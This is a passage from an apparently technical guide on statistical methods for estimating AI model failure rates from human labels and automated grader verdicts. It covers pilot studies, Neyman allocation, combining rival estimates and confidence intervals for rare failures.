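The unknown mean cancels in X − X′. When costs and readings are independent, the average of D + D′ is twice the average cost and the average of (X − X′)² is twice the variance, so the average reward is the negative of the product of average cost and variance. Costs may vary from reading to reading, so the method suits human raters paid by the hour. The guarantee is weaker than with equal prices because the regret bound grows roughly as the square root of total spending instead of its logarithm.

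#### The experiments

Neufeld and colleagues tested four bandit algorithms. In the simplest experiment, two methods had the same mean, and each method's readings took one of two values, which differed in size between the methods. Across a million readings, Thompson sampling did best when either method had a high variance, and UCB-V, which uses estimated variances, did best when the variances were moderate or low.

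A second experiment estimated the price of a financial option that pays out only if interest rates end above a set level. The 16 methods were importance samplers that pushed the simulated rates upwards by different amounts. Thompson sampling clearly did best over long runs, beating an older adaptive technique that draws from a changing mixture of samplers. But the older technique beat UCB1 throughout, and at one of the three levels tested it also beat every bandit algorithm early on. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that it benefited from mixing samplers, while the bandit algorithms are designed to find a single best one. This fits the earlier example in which two samplers together were about 25 times better than either alone.

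The third experiment compared three versions of a statistical simulation, with 400, 2,000 and 8,000 steps, and measured the processor time each one used. The best version changed with the size of the dataset. Similarly, the method an evaluator chose for one model might not be the best for the next.

These results are good for fast computer simulations, where a million readings is reasonable, but human labels arrive slowly and often in batches. In *Variance-Optimal Arm Selection*, Khurshid, Ghatak and Abdulla (2025) offer an algorithm that suits batches better. It splits the budget into equal rounds, samples the remaining methods equally in each round and then drops half of them, so four methods would need only two rounds. They designed it to find the method with the highest variance, but note that their framework extends to the lowest.

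Choosing a method after every reading does not make rare failures easier to compare. Khurshid and colleagues also analyse a rule that does this, and prove that for readings between 0 and 1 it gives an inferior method at most about 8 ln n/δ² readings, where n is the budget and δ is the gap between the variances. For plain labels and the sampler with half their variance, δ is 0.0098. With a budget of 10,000 readings, the bound is about 770,000, which exceeds the budget and so guarantees nothing, though the rule may perform much better than the bound.

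Bias is more dangerous in a bandit rule than in a single pilot, because the rule repeatedly uses the biased readings to allocate the budget. If the reward is the negative square of each reading, a yes-or-no reading earns −1 when it reports a failure and 0 otherwise, so the algorithm will favour whichever method reports the fewest failures. If a grader misses most failures, the algorithm will steadily move the budget towards it.

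### When to skip the pilot

If all the methods give unbiased yes-or-no readings, the evaluator can use the cheapest. Otherwise, she should work out the cost of a pilot that can detect a twofold difference, which takes 23 readings from each method for graded scores, or 11 failures from each when failures are rare. If that is more than half the budget, she should skip the pilot. This threshold is a rule of thumb. A pilot slightly over it does little harm if both methods are already set up and their readings count towards the final estimate, but a much smaller one may lead her to pick the noisier method, as in plan B.

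By this rule, with a budget of 1,000 readings, she would normally run a pilot to compare two graded scoring methods. She would skip it in the running example, because finding 22 failures would take more readings than she has.

Skipping the pilot does not mean choosing blindly. For reweighted samples, she can estimate the variance from the design. If θ is the failure rate and w is the average weight that the sampler would give to failures from ordinary traffic, the variance of a reading is

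θw − θ²

With w = 1, this is the variance of plain random sampling, so a sampler at the same price is better only if w is below 1. Plan B gives every failure a weight of 5, so she could reject it without buying any readings. In traffic, 55% of failures are on risky requests. The design that drew half its sample from risky requests gives those failures a weight of 0.2 and the other 45% a weight of 1.8. The average is 0.92, an 8% advantage. A pilot would need 75,000 readings per method to confirm it.

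To estimate w for a new sampler, the evaluator needs a list of failures from random traffic, which an earlier model's evaluation may supply. The new model may fail on different inputs, so she should prefer a sampler that doesn't give any plausible kind of failure a very large weight. The money saved on the pilot is better spent on checking the methods for bias.

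## Allocating the budget when the pilot is noisy

When every part of a design needs its own readings, a pilot has to estimate how the parts' standard deviations compare. Any error in that comparison carries over into the main phase, and some errors are far more harmful than others.

### How the plug-in rule fails

Suppose an evaluator uses the grader's verdicts to choose which outputs humans label. She spends $1,000 on 20,000 verdicts, enough to estimate the shares of flagged and unflagged outputs precisely, and $4,000 on 800 human labels. If she knew the standard deviation within each stratum, she would label 276 flagged outputs and 524 unflagged ones, for a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. Since she doesn't, she runs a pilot of 100 labels in each stratum and keeps the other 600 for the main phase.

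Unflagged outputs fail about 0.21% of the time, so the chance that 100 of them include no failures is 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or 81%. If that happens in the pilot, their estimated standard deviation is zero, and Neyman's formula assigns all 600 remaining labels to flagged outputs. The estimated failure rate for the unflagged stratum then stays at zero, so the overall estimate settles near 4.74% × 38% = 1.8%, however many labels she uses in the main phase.

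The standard error does not reveal the problem, because it is calculated as if the unflagged stratum had no variance. It comes out at 0.10 points, less than half of what she could achieve if she knew the true standard deviations. A typical 95% confidence interval would run from 1.6% to 2.0%, and such intervals would contain the true rate only about half the time. The wrong standard deviation biases the estimate as well as making it less precise, because the unflagged stratum gets no readings in the main phase.

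A pilot that finds exactly one unflagged failure, which happens 17% of the time, causes the opposite mistake. The estimated standard deviation is then 0.1, more than twice the true value of 0.046, and the rule assigns 81% of the main phase to unflagged outputs, although the best share is 65%. This raises the variance by only about 14%.

A formula that Yamin gives for two treatment groups explains the difference, and it also holds for two strata. If π is the fraction of readings that goes to one part and π* is the best fraction, the extra variance as a proportion of the minimum is

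(π − π*)²/(π(1 − π))

The numerator grows with the size of the mistake. The denominator approaches zero when either part gets almost no labels, so mistakes near the extremes greatly increase the variance. If the rule gave unflagged outputs 1% of the labels, the variance would be about 43 times the minimum.

### When an equal split does better

Cai and Rafi (2024), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, ask when the plug-in rule is worse than ignoring the pilot and splitting the main phase equally. They study experiments with a treatment group and a control group, which are equivalent to two strata of equal size and cost. They keep the pilot at a fixed size as the main phase grows, so errors in the estimated standard deviations do not disappear as they do in most earlier theory, where the pilot grows too.

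Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the true standard deviations, and let Z be the factor by which the pilot gets their ratio wrong. Multiplied by the number of readings in the main phase, the variance under the plug-in rule is

σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₁σ₂(Z + 1/Z)

and the variance under an equal split is 2σ₁² + 2σ₂². Write ρ for the true ratio σ₁/σ₂. Dividing both expressions by σ₁σ₂ shows that the plug-in rule does worse on average whenever

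average of (Z + 1/Z) > ρ + 1/ρ

The left side equals 2 when the pilot is exactly right, and the right side equals 2 when the standard deviations are equal. The rule therefore loses when the pilot's error is larger, on this scale, than the difference between the standard deviations.

The table shows the ratios for which an equal split wins. The pilot sizes count both groups together.

| Distribution of readings | Pilot of 20 | Pilot of 50 |
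|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 to 1.43 | 0.81 to 1.23 |
| Strongly skewed (chi-squared) | 0.49 to 2.22 | 0.64 to 1.61 |

The range is wider for skewed readings because they have higher kurtosis. With m pilot readings from each group, and kurtoses κ₁ and κ₂, the range extends roughly

√((κ₁ + κ₂ − 2)/(4m))

on either side of 1. This is also the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated ratio. The approximation assumes that extreme readings are rare, and it is too optimistic when they aren't.

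Cai and Rafi found that the standard deviations were close to equal in most of the first ten completed experiments in an economics registry. In a French study of parental involvement in schools, for example, nearly all the standard deviation ratios for individual students were between 0.89 and 1.05. The exception was a savings experiment in the Philippines, where one group's change in savings after a year had a standard deviation 3.1 times another's. Even with a ratio that large, the pilot would have needed about 475 people before Neyman allocation beat an equal split, because a few savers moved very large sums, giving kurtoses as high as 310.

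Cai and Rafi also show that the possible loss, unlike the possible gain, has no upper limit, although typical losses are much smaller. In simulations with a pilot of 20 and equal standard deviations, the plug-in rule raised the mean squared error by 2.9% for normal readings, 17% for skewed readings and 26% for the distribution with the heaviest tail. With a pilot of 50, the increases fell to 1.5%, 6.4% and 13%. They accept that a 2.9% loss is worthwhile for a chance of halving the variance.

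Blackwell, Pashley and Valentino (2023) are more favourable to pilots. In *Batch Adaptive Designs to Improve Efficiency in Social Science Experiments*, they argue that Neyman allocation based on a pilot can reach the same statistical power as a traditional design with significantly fewer units. Cai and Rafi reply that the theory behind this argument assumes large pilots, and that the simulations use only normally distributed readings. For readings that are close to normal, such as averages of several graded scores, Cai and Rafi's own results mostly support Blackwell and colleagues.

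When failures are rare, the kurtosis of the labels can be higher than in the savings experiment. In the running example, it is about 474 for a label on an unflagged output. Pilots also tend to have few labels per stratum. A pilot of 200 labels spread evenly over ten strata has only 20 in each.

### Neyman's formula with interval midpoints

Ignoring the pilot wastes the information it does contain. Yamin proposes a compromise that moves away from the default split only as far as the evidence justifies. The evaluator computes a confidence interval for each standard deviation and puts the midpoints into Neyman's formula. If the intervals are 0.20 to 0.40 for one group and 0.10 to 0.30 for the other, the midpoints are 0.30 and 0.20, so the first group gets 60% of the main-phase budget.

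The midpoints come from minimising the worst possible loss. For two groups, the extra variance from giving the first a fraction π is

((1 − π)σ₁ − πσ₂)²/(π(1 − π))

For any π, this is largest either when σ₁ is at the top of its interval and σ₂ at the bottom, or the reverse. Raising π reduces the first of these losses and increases the second, so the best π makes them equal. Writing u for the upper end of an interval and l for the lower end, this means

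(1 − π)u₁ − πl₂ = πu₂ − (1 − π)l₁

and therefore

π = (u₁ + l₁)/(u₁ + l₁ + u₂ + l₂)

which is Neyman's formula applied to the midpoints. The evaluator can also report the worst-case loss itself, since the true loss will exceed it no more than 5% of the time if the intervals jointly have 95% confidence.

In the running example, each stratum's midpoint has to be multiplied by its share. After a pilot with no failures among 100 unflagged outputs, the exact interval for their standard deviation runs from 0 to 0.20, because a failure rate of up to 4.3% is still plausible. If 38 of the 100 flagged outputs failed, their interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.50. The products are

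unflagged: 0.953 × 0.101 = 0.096

flagged: 0.047 × 0.473 = 0.022

so 81% of the main phase goes to unflagged outputs. The plug-in rule would have given them nothing.

The best share is 65%, so the midpoint rule raises the variance by about 16% after such a pilot, and by about 18% on average over all possible pilots. An equal split would raise it by only 10%, but the midpoint rule can do much better if the grader is worse than this one. If unflagged outputs really failed 4.3% of the time, an equal split could have 64% more variance than the best split, while the midpoint rule would have about 5% more.

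The choice of interval matters a lot here. Yamin's general-purpose interval works for any readings between 0 and 1, but with 100 readings it extends 0.30 on either side of the estimate. Using it in the example would raise the variance by 63%. The exact interval for yes-or-no readings is much narrower when failures are rare.

#### Simulated pilots of 30 and 500

Yamin tested the rules on data from four published field experiments, drawing 500 simulated pilots of each size. For three of the nine designs, the table shows the average percentage by which each rule's variance exceeded the minimum. The default is an equal split in the first design, a larger control group in the second, and proportional allocation with equal treatment and control groups in the third.

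| Design | Default split | Plug-in, pilot of 30 | Midpoints, pilot of 30 | Plug-in, pilot of 500 | Midpoints, pilot of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callbacks for job applicants, two groups | 0.84 | Infinite | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Incentives to collect HIV results, five groups | 1.76 | Infinite | 1.76 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Job applications, two groups in each of two strata | 5.59 | 72.13 | 5.59 | 3.86 | 2.94 |

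An infinite loss means that the rule left a group with no readings after at least one of the 500 pilots. With a pilot of 30, this happened in six of the nine designs. The midpoint rule never moved from the default at that size because its general-purpose intervals were too wide to justify a change.

The callback experiment most resembles a failure-rate evaluation, since employers called back only 9.7% of one group and 6.4% of the other. With a pilot of 30, the plug-in rule lowered the average chance of detecting an effect from 80% to 50%, although even perfect knowledge of the variances would have saved less than 1% of the sample.

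The argument for caution applies mainly to small pilots. With a pilot of 500, both rules beat the default in the three designs shown, and the plug-in rule was slightly better than the midpoint rule in two of the seven two-group designs.

### How much of the budget to spend on the pilot

Yamin recommends a pilot of about n^(2/3) readings from a total budget of n, which is 100 out of 1,000 or 466 out of 10,000. The same exponent applies to a pilot that chooses between rival methods, and for the same reason. A larger pilot leads to a better allocation, but the evaluator has to divide more readings before she has data to guide the split. A pilot of fixed size would stop improving the allocation as the budget grew, and a pilot that took a fixed percentage of the budget would eventually use too many readings.

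Yamin proves that with this pilot size the midpoint rule's worst-case loss stays within a constant factor of the best possible loss. The result describes how the loss shrinks as the budget grows, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular pilot will include any failures. In the running example, the recommended pilot uses 88 of the 800 labels, 44 in each stratum, and has a 91% chance of containing no unflagged failures.

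A pilot costs more if its readings don't count towards the final estimate, for example because the evaluator changed the rater instructions afterwards. In that case, it can beat an equal split with no pilot only if its share of the budget is at most

(σ₁ − σ₂)²/(2(σ₁² + σ₂²))

even if it reveals the standard deviations perfectly. When one standard deviation is twice the other, the limit is 10% of the budget. When one is four times the other, it is about 26%.

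For strata, WS replaces σ, and the limit in the running example is 8.7%, or 70 of the 800 labels. A separate pilot of 200 labels would therefore use more labels than it could save. A pilot can have little to gain even when two strata have very different failure rates, because a stratum's large share can offset its small standard deviation.

### Comparing the safeguards

The following table applies several rules to the running example after a pilot of 100 labels in each stratum. The last two columns show how far each rule raises the variance of the main-phase estimate above the minimum.

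| Rule | Share of labels on unflagged outputs if the pilot finds no failures there | Extra variance in that case | Average extra variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in rule | 0% | No main-phase estimate | No main-phase estimate |
| At least 10% for each stratum | 10% | 342% | 280% |
| At least 30% for each stratum | 30% | 60% | 49% |
| Shrinkage towards an equal split | 17% | 171% | 139% |
| Proportional allocation | 95% | 197% | 197% |
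| Equal split | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Interval midpoints | 81% | 16% | 18% |
| Half a failure and half a success added to each stratum | 74% | 4% | 8% |
| Earlier model's failure rate, wrong by a factor of two | 57% or 73% | 3% | 3% |

#### A minimum share for every part

A minimum share guarantees that every stratum gets some main-phase labels, so the estimate stays unbiased. But a low minimum can still leave the standard error large. With a 10% minimum, the unflagged stratum would get 60 labels if the pilot found no failures there, and the standard error would be 0.57 points, larger than with human labels and no grader.

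Yamin points out that a high minimum keeps the allocation away from the best one even after a large pilot has measured the variances well. No single minimum works in every case. In the callback experiment, the plug-in rule with a 10% minimum still had an average loss of 65% after a pilot of 30.

#### Shrinkage towards a default

Cai and Rafi tried three ways of pulling the plug-in allocation back towards an equal split. The first uses the equal split unless a statistical test finds that the variances differ. The second adds a fraction of each group's estimated standard deviation to the other's (0.2 in the table). The third raises the estimated ratio of standard deviations to a power below 1. All three reduce the loss when the true standard deviations are similar but give up some of the gain when they differ. Cai and Rafi tentatively prefer the third because it gave up the least of that gain.

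None of these methods works well when a stratum shows no failures in the pilot. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so the third method would send the stratum no labels. The test estimates its own margin of error from the pilot, so a stratum with identical readings appears to have no error. In the example, the test would show an overwhelming difference between the strata, and the evaluator would follow the plug-in rule. Cai and Rafi avoid the problem by using an equal split whenever an estimated standard deviation is zero. With that addition, the plug-in rule's average loss in the example is 11%, slightly more than the loss from ignoring the pilot.

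The choice of default also matters. With k strata, dividing the money equally gives at most k times the minimum variance. Proportional allocation at equal prices can give up to 1/w times the minimum variance, where w is the smallest stratum's share. This is a factor of 21 for the flagged outputs. Proportional allocation does badly in the running example because the grader has concentrated the failures in a small stratum.

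Equal spending does badly when a small stratum has no such concentration. In the earlier design with ordinary and adversarial traffic, where attacks made up 1% of requests, spending half the money on probes would raise the variance by 66%. Using Neyman's formula with the known shares and prices, and assuming equal standard deviations, would raise it by only 14%. The evaluator should base her default on what she already knows about the strata, and a grader that catches most failures is good evidence that the standard deviations differ.

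#### Raised estimates

Instead of adjusting the allocation, the evaluator can raise the estimated standard deviations, as Lee and colleagues did when choosing among graders. For yes-or-no readings, she can add half a failure and half a success to each stratum's pilot results. After 100 unflagged labels without a failure, the estimated rate is 0.5/101, or about 0.5%. This does well in the table partly because 0.5% happens to be close enough to the true rate of 0.21%. The half-failure is an assumption about how rare failures are, so she should check how much the allocation changes if she adds a whole failure instead. In this example, the average loss would rise from 8% to 17%.

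#### Data from an earlier model

Labels from a previous version of the model require no new labeling and may be far more informative than a new pilot. If the previous version's failure rate in the unflagged stratum was half or twice the current one, using it to set the allocation would raise the variance by only 3%. Even a tenfold error would raise it by about 33%. These increases are small because the allocation depends on the square root of the failure rate, and the flagged stratum limits how far the split can move.

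The new model may fail in a new way. Yamin raises a similar objection to relying on prior beliefs, which have the most influence when the pilot is least informative. An evaluation log is better evidence than a guess, but it can be misleading if the model or its users have changed a lot. The evaluator can reduce this risk by assuming a somewhat higher failure rate than the old one wherever the old labels showed few failures.

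### Updating the allocation in several waves

An evaluator can reduce the effect of a misleading pilot by dividing the main phase into waves and revising the allocation after each one. But if every wave uses the same plug-in rule, a stratum with an estimated standard deviation of zero gets no more labels, so its estimate never changes.

*Adaptive Strategy for Stratified Monte Carlo Sampling* (Carpentier, Munos and Antos, 2015) avoids this by replacing each stratum's estimated standard deviation with an upper bound. The bound is high when a stratum has few readings, so an undersampled stratum eventually gets more. The paper treats the choice of stratum as a bandit problem, but every stratum has to keep being sampled because each contributes to the answer, unlike in a bandit that chooses among rival methods.

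The excess over the minimum variance provably shrinks roughly as n^(−3/2), where n is the number of readings, with a constant that depends on how unequal the strata's variances are. A second guarantee doesn't depend on that inequality, but it shrinks only as n^(−7/6). Because the minimum variance shrinks as 1/n, halving the ratio of excess to minimum variance under the second guarantee would take about 64 times as many readings.

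*Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) applies a similar method to estimating a model's average loss from a limited number of labels. It starts with two labels in each stratum and adds a term proportional to √(log n/nᵢ) to the estimated variance, where n is the total budget and nᵢ is the stratum's current number of labels. In the running example, with a constant of 1, this term would still be 0.26 after 100 unflagged labels. The true variance is 0.0021, so the allocation would depend almost entirely on the added term.

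When failures are rare, later waves may come too late to help. Finding even the three failures a pilot needs would take about 1,430 unflagged labels on average, more than the evaluator's whole budget. In the version of the example with risky and routine requests, routine requests fail 1% of the time, so finding three failures would take about 300 labels, and a second or third wave could use those labels.

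Each wave also takes time, because the evaluator has to wait for the raters to finish before planning the next one. If she draws fresh traffic each time, usage may change between waves. She can avoid this problem by drawing and grading all the outputs at the start, then choosing which ones to label in each wave.

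## Combining the results and reporting the uncertainty

Once all the readings are in, the evaluator has to turn them into one failure rate with an interval around it. If her design uses several methods in different roles, she should first correct each grader with the human labels, then combine any rival methods within each stratum, and finally add up the strata, weighting each by its share of the population.

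The evaluator has to count labels and verdicts separately when computing the standard error. In the running example, with 935 random labels and 6,540 verdicts, treating every verdict as a label would give a standard error of 0.17 percentage points instead of the correct 0.39.

The stratum weights come from the population, so the results can't distort them. But the weights for rival methods depend on variances, which the evaluator usually has to estimate from the same readings she is averaging.

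### What estimated weights do to normal readings

Let x̄ be a sample's average, n its size and s² its estimated variance. The usual estimate for rival methods is

estimate = Σ (n/s²)x̄ / Σ (n/s²)

which is inverse-variance weighting with s² in place of the true variance. Statisticians call it the Graybill–Deal estimator, after a 1959 paper. Hedayat, Sinha and Nie (2018), in *Revisiting a General Pattern of Domination Using the Graybill–Deal Estimator*, review what is known about it. For normally distributed readings it is unbiased, because a normal sample's average and its estimated variance are independent. A sample that happens to come out low is no more likely to look precise.

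With two normal samples, the weighted estimate has a lower variance than either sample's average, whatever the true variances are, if both samples have at least 11 readings, or if one has 10 and the other has at least 19. The 1959 paper gave the first condition and a later paper added the second, according to Nie, Sinha and Hedayat in *Performance of the Graybill-Deal Estimator via Pitman Closeness Criterion*.

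The threshold comes from the case where one sample is much noisier than the other. Let ε be the small ratio of the better average's variance to the noisier one's, which is roughly the weight the noisier sample deserves. If the evaluator gives it R times that weight, the variance of the estimate changes by a factor of about

1 − 2Rε + R²ε

Adding the noisier sample therefore helps only if the average of R² is less than twice the average of R. With 11 readings in each sample, the average of R² and twice the average of R are both 2.5. With 10 in each, the average of R² is 2.83 and twice the average of R is 2.57, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the noisier sample.

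These requirements are modest. Nie and colleagues report that five readings in each sample are enough for the weighted estimate to be closer to the truth than either average at least half the time. Estimating the weights also adds little variance. For two normal samples of size n with equal true variances, using estimated weights instead of equal weights raises the variance of the combined estimate by a proportion of exactly 1/n, or 5% when n is 20.

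### Why rare failures are different

The estimated variance of a sample of yes-or-no results is calculated from the sample's average, so the two are not independent. When failures are rare, a sample with fewer failures looks more precise.

Suppose two firms each label 200 random outputs and find 2 and 6 failures. The observed rates are 1% and 3%, with estimated variances per output of 0.0099 and 0.0291. Inverse-variance weighting gives the first firm's sample 75% of the weight, so the combined estimate is 1.5%. Pooling the counts gives 8 failures in 400 outputs, or 2%. The weighted estimate is lower and also appears more precise, with a standard error of 0.61 percentage points against 0.70.

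This bias doesn't average out. For two samples of equal size, the weighted estimate is close to the harmonic mean of the two rates, which on average lowers it by the equivalent of one failure in the combined total. If the true rate is 2%, two samples of 200 would contain 8 failures on average, but the weighted estimate would average about 1.75%, which corresponds to 7.

If an evaluator weights samples by their estimated precision, a sample with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so it gets all the weight and the combined estimate is zero. Suppose ten raters each label 100 of the 1,000 outputs in the running example, which contain about 20 failures. There is a 76% chance that at least one rater finds no failures, which would make the combined estimate zero.

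*Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* (Nyaga and Arbyn, 2024) discusses the same problem in medicine, where researchers combine proportions from different studies. Software often drops studies with no events because it can't compute their weights. That biases the estimate in the other direction, since the dropped studies have the lowest rates. Another common fix, adding half an event to the count, can leave most of the bias in place. With 0 and 4 failures in two samples of 200, adding half a failure and half a success to each gives a weighted estimate of 0.45%, while the pooled rate is 1%.

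Skewed scores can cause similar problems. *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses* (2019) found that the link between estimates and their estimated variances biased the averages and made the confidence intervals too narrow, especially in small samples.

The best remedy for yes-or-no readings is to divide total failures by total readings. Nyaga and Arbyn show that this is the maximum likelihood estimate when every sample has the same underlying rate. It is still inverse-variance weighting, because unbiased yes-or-no methods have the same variance per reading, which makes the correct weights proportional to sample size.

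When the methods choose inputs differently, the evaluator can calculate each method's weight in the combined estimate from the design. The earlier formula gives a reading's variance as θw − θ², where θ is the failure rate and w is the average weight on a failure. If she uses the same θ for every method, each method's weight in the combined estimate is proportional to n/(w − θ), where n is its number of readings, and chance differences in the number of failures can't affect it. In the earlier example, w was 0.92 for the sampler that drew half its inputs from risky requests and 1 for plain sampling. With equal numbers of readings, the first sampler would get 52% of the weight in the combined estimate.

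She could also estimate the variances from one set of readings and average a second set, as Lee and colleagues do. This prevents bias, but a variance estimate of zero from the first set would still distort the weights unless she raises the estimates.

### Reusing the pilot readings

The evaluator can include pilot readings in the final estimate only if the pilot and the main phase drew inputs from the same population and their raters used the same definition of failure. Even then, the pilot's results may have influenced how many further readings each stratum received.

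Pooling the pilot readings with the new ones does not bias the estimate if the readings are normal and the allocation depends only on the estimated variances. With rare failures, a pilot that happens to find few failures makes a stratum's variance look small, so the stratum gets fewer new readings to offset the low result. A pilot that happens to find many failures leads to more new readings, which dilute the high result. The pooled estimate is therefore too low on average.

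The size of the downward bias depends on the allocation rule. In the earlier example, with 100 pilot labels in each of the flagged and unflagged strata and 600 labels still to buy, the plug-in rule often assigns no more labels to the unflagged stratum. Pooling the pilot and main-phase labels would then make the overall estimate 0.13 points too low on average. If the evaluator adds half a failure and half a success to each stratum's pilot results before allocating, the bias falls to a negligible 0.003 points.

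The next table compares her options under that safer rule. The last column shows the increase in mean squared error over the best possible split of all 800 labels.

| Use of the 200 pilot labels | Bias (points) | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them after allocating | None | 44% |
| Average the pilot and main-phase estimates, with weights of 25% and 75% fixed beforehand | None | 8% |
| Pool them with the main-phase labels in each stratum | −0.003 | About 0% |

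Discarding the pilot is the simplest way to avoid bias, but it wastes a quarter of the labels. Averaging the pilot and main-phase estimates with weights fixed beforehand also avoids bias and wastes much less. The average is unbiased because the pilot estimate is unbiased and, provided that each stratum gets some new labels, so is the main-phase estimate, whatever the pilot results. Pooling the labels from both phases is slightly better if the allocation rule guarantees every stratum a reasonable number of new labels.

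Using a pilot to choose between rival methods can bias the estimate. Suppose two firms each label 100 outputs, the true failure rate is 2%, and the evaluator hires the firm whose labels have the lower estimated variance. That is the firm that found fewer failures, and its pilot labels show an average failure rate of only about 1.2%. If she keeps the winner's pilot labels and discards the loser's, her estimate will be too low. Keeping both sets removes this bias, because the total number of labels no longer depends on which firm won.

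#### Reusing labels to set the grader's weight

Two-phase designs raise a similar question, because the evaluator usually estimates the weight b on the grader's verdicts from the same labels that she uses to correct them. Cowen-Breen and colleagues derive the resulting bias. If G is the verdict on one labelled output and b̂ is the estimated weight, the size of the bias is

(share of graded outputs without a label) × |Cov(G, b̂)|

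As the number of verdicts grows while the number of labels stays fixed, the first factor approaches 1 and the bias rises towards a fixed limit. This is why the intervals for several graders missed the true value slightly too often at large budgets.

With a single yes-or-no grader and randomly chosen labels, this bias disappears as long as the labelled sample includes both flagged and unflagged outputs. The corrected estimate is then a weighted average of the failure rates among flagged and unflagged labelled outputs, with each rate weighted by that verdict's share of all graded outputs. Both failure rates are unbiased, however many flagged outputs the sample contains. With several graders, or one that gives scores on a scale, the evaluator can avoid the bias by taking b from an earlier model's labels.

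This all assumes that she chose the labelled outputs at random, or at known rates that she adjusts for. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that corrected tests kept their error rates close to the intended 5% under many kinds of judge bias when the labels were a random sample, but did worse when the choice of outputs was related to the missing labels. Labels that developers collected while investigating complaints would probably not meet this assumption.

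### Testing whether the methods agree

Combining estimates from different methods makes sense only if the methods measure the same failure rate, so the evaluator should compare the estimates first. The usual test divides the difference between two estimated rates by its standard error, which for independent samples is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂.

The two firms that found 2 and 6 failures, each in 200 outputs, have estimated failure rates that differ by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. This is consistent with equal underlying rates. An exact test gives a similar answer without assuming that the difference is normally distributed. If the underlying rates are equal, each failure is equally likely to fall in either sample, and eight failures would split at least as unevenly as 6 to 2 about 28% of the time.

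They are also consistent with very different ones, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points. With five or fewer failures in total, the exact test can't give a significant result at the 5% level, because even a 5–0 split would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

Even with larger samples, the test may miss a serious bias. If people labelled 200 outputs in the running example and the grader judged another 200, the test would detect the grader's 2.74-point bias only about a third of the time. The test is much more powerful when both methods judge the same outputs, as in the earlier check for bias.

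For more than two methods, the standard test is Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distances between each estimate and the weighted average, each divided by its estimated variance. *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* notes that Q does not follow its assumed distribution when the weights are estimated. The evaluator also can't compute Q if any sample has no failures, which can happen when failures are rare. She can instead shuffle the pooled results among the samples many times and count how often the failures are spread at least as unevenly as in the original results.

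The evaluator shouldn't use a test this weak to decide whether to combine the methods. *Cardiovascular risks and elevation of serum DHT vary by route*, a medical review of trials with few events, likewise does not use the Q test to choose its statistical model. The design of the evaluation provides better evidence, such as whether both methods used the same inputs and the same written definition of a failure. The test is mainly useful for catching large errors.

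#### When the methods disagree

If the methods clearly disagree, she should report each rate with its own interval and look for the cause. Finding it may take only a few minutes when both methods judged the same outputs. In the running example, the grader and the human would disagree on about 5 of 160 shared outputs, and reading those would show that the grader had marked acceptable outputs as failures. She could then treat the grader as a proxy and correct its estimate.

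Medical researchers often use a *random-effects model* instead, which assumes that each study has its own true rate and estimates the average of those rates. It adds the estimated variance between studies to each study's own variance, which makes the weights more equal. Nyaga and Arbyn warn that such adjustments don't fix a model that leaves out important differences between the studies.

A standard random-effects calculation can give a meaningless result when an evaluator has only two methods. If 1,000 human labels gave a failure rate of 2.0% and 20,000 raw grader verdicts gave 4.7%, the calculation would weight them almost equally and report about 3.4%. This average makes sense only if the methods' biases are as likely to be positive as negative. An evaluator who needs a single figure should use the human rate, corrected with the grader's verdicts if that helps.

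### Intervals for few or no failures

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it fails on small benchmarks. On a tool-use test with 20 questions, some intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width because the model got every question right or every question wrong. In simulations with 100 questions and true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

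Low failure rates make the problem worse. With 100 labels and a true rate of 2%, there is a 13% chance of finding no failures. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, so it contains the true rate at most 87% of the time.

*Bootstrap* intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, have the same defect, because if a sample has no failures, its resamples have none either. Arawjo advises against them for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

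Three better methods are easy to compute:

- The Wilson interval contains every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that the candidate rate would imply.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact test would not reject. It covers the truth at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary.
- A Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After x failures in n readings, it takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1.

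For 200 labels, they give the following ranges, in per cent:

| Failures | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1.9 | 0 to 1.8 | 0.01 to 1.8 |
| 2 | −0.4 to 2.4 | 0.3 to 3.6 | 0.1 to 3.6 | 0.3 to 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 to 5.4 | 1.4 to 6.4 | 1.1 to 6.4 | 1.4 to 6.4 |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval, and Arawjo also chooses Wilson for small samples of yes-or-no results. If the purpose is to show that a failure rate is below some limit, Clopper–Pearson is safer because its coverage never falls below 95%.

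When there are no failures, the evaluator can find an upper limit in her head. If the true rate is p, the chance of n readings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p,

upper limit ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After 200 labels without a failure, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/200, or 1.5%. The limit in the table is higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which changes the 3 to 3.7. By the same rule, showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels without a failure, which would cost $15,000 at $5 each.

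#### A stratum with no failures

These methods apply to a single random sample, but a stratified sample can contain many failures overall and none in an important stratum. Suppose that in the earlier plan, with 310 flagged and 580 unflagged labels, 118 flagged outputs failed and no unflagged ones did. The estimate would be 1.8%, with a normal interval of about 1.5% to 2.1% that doesn't account for any failures the grader missed.

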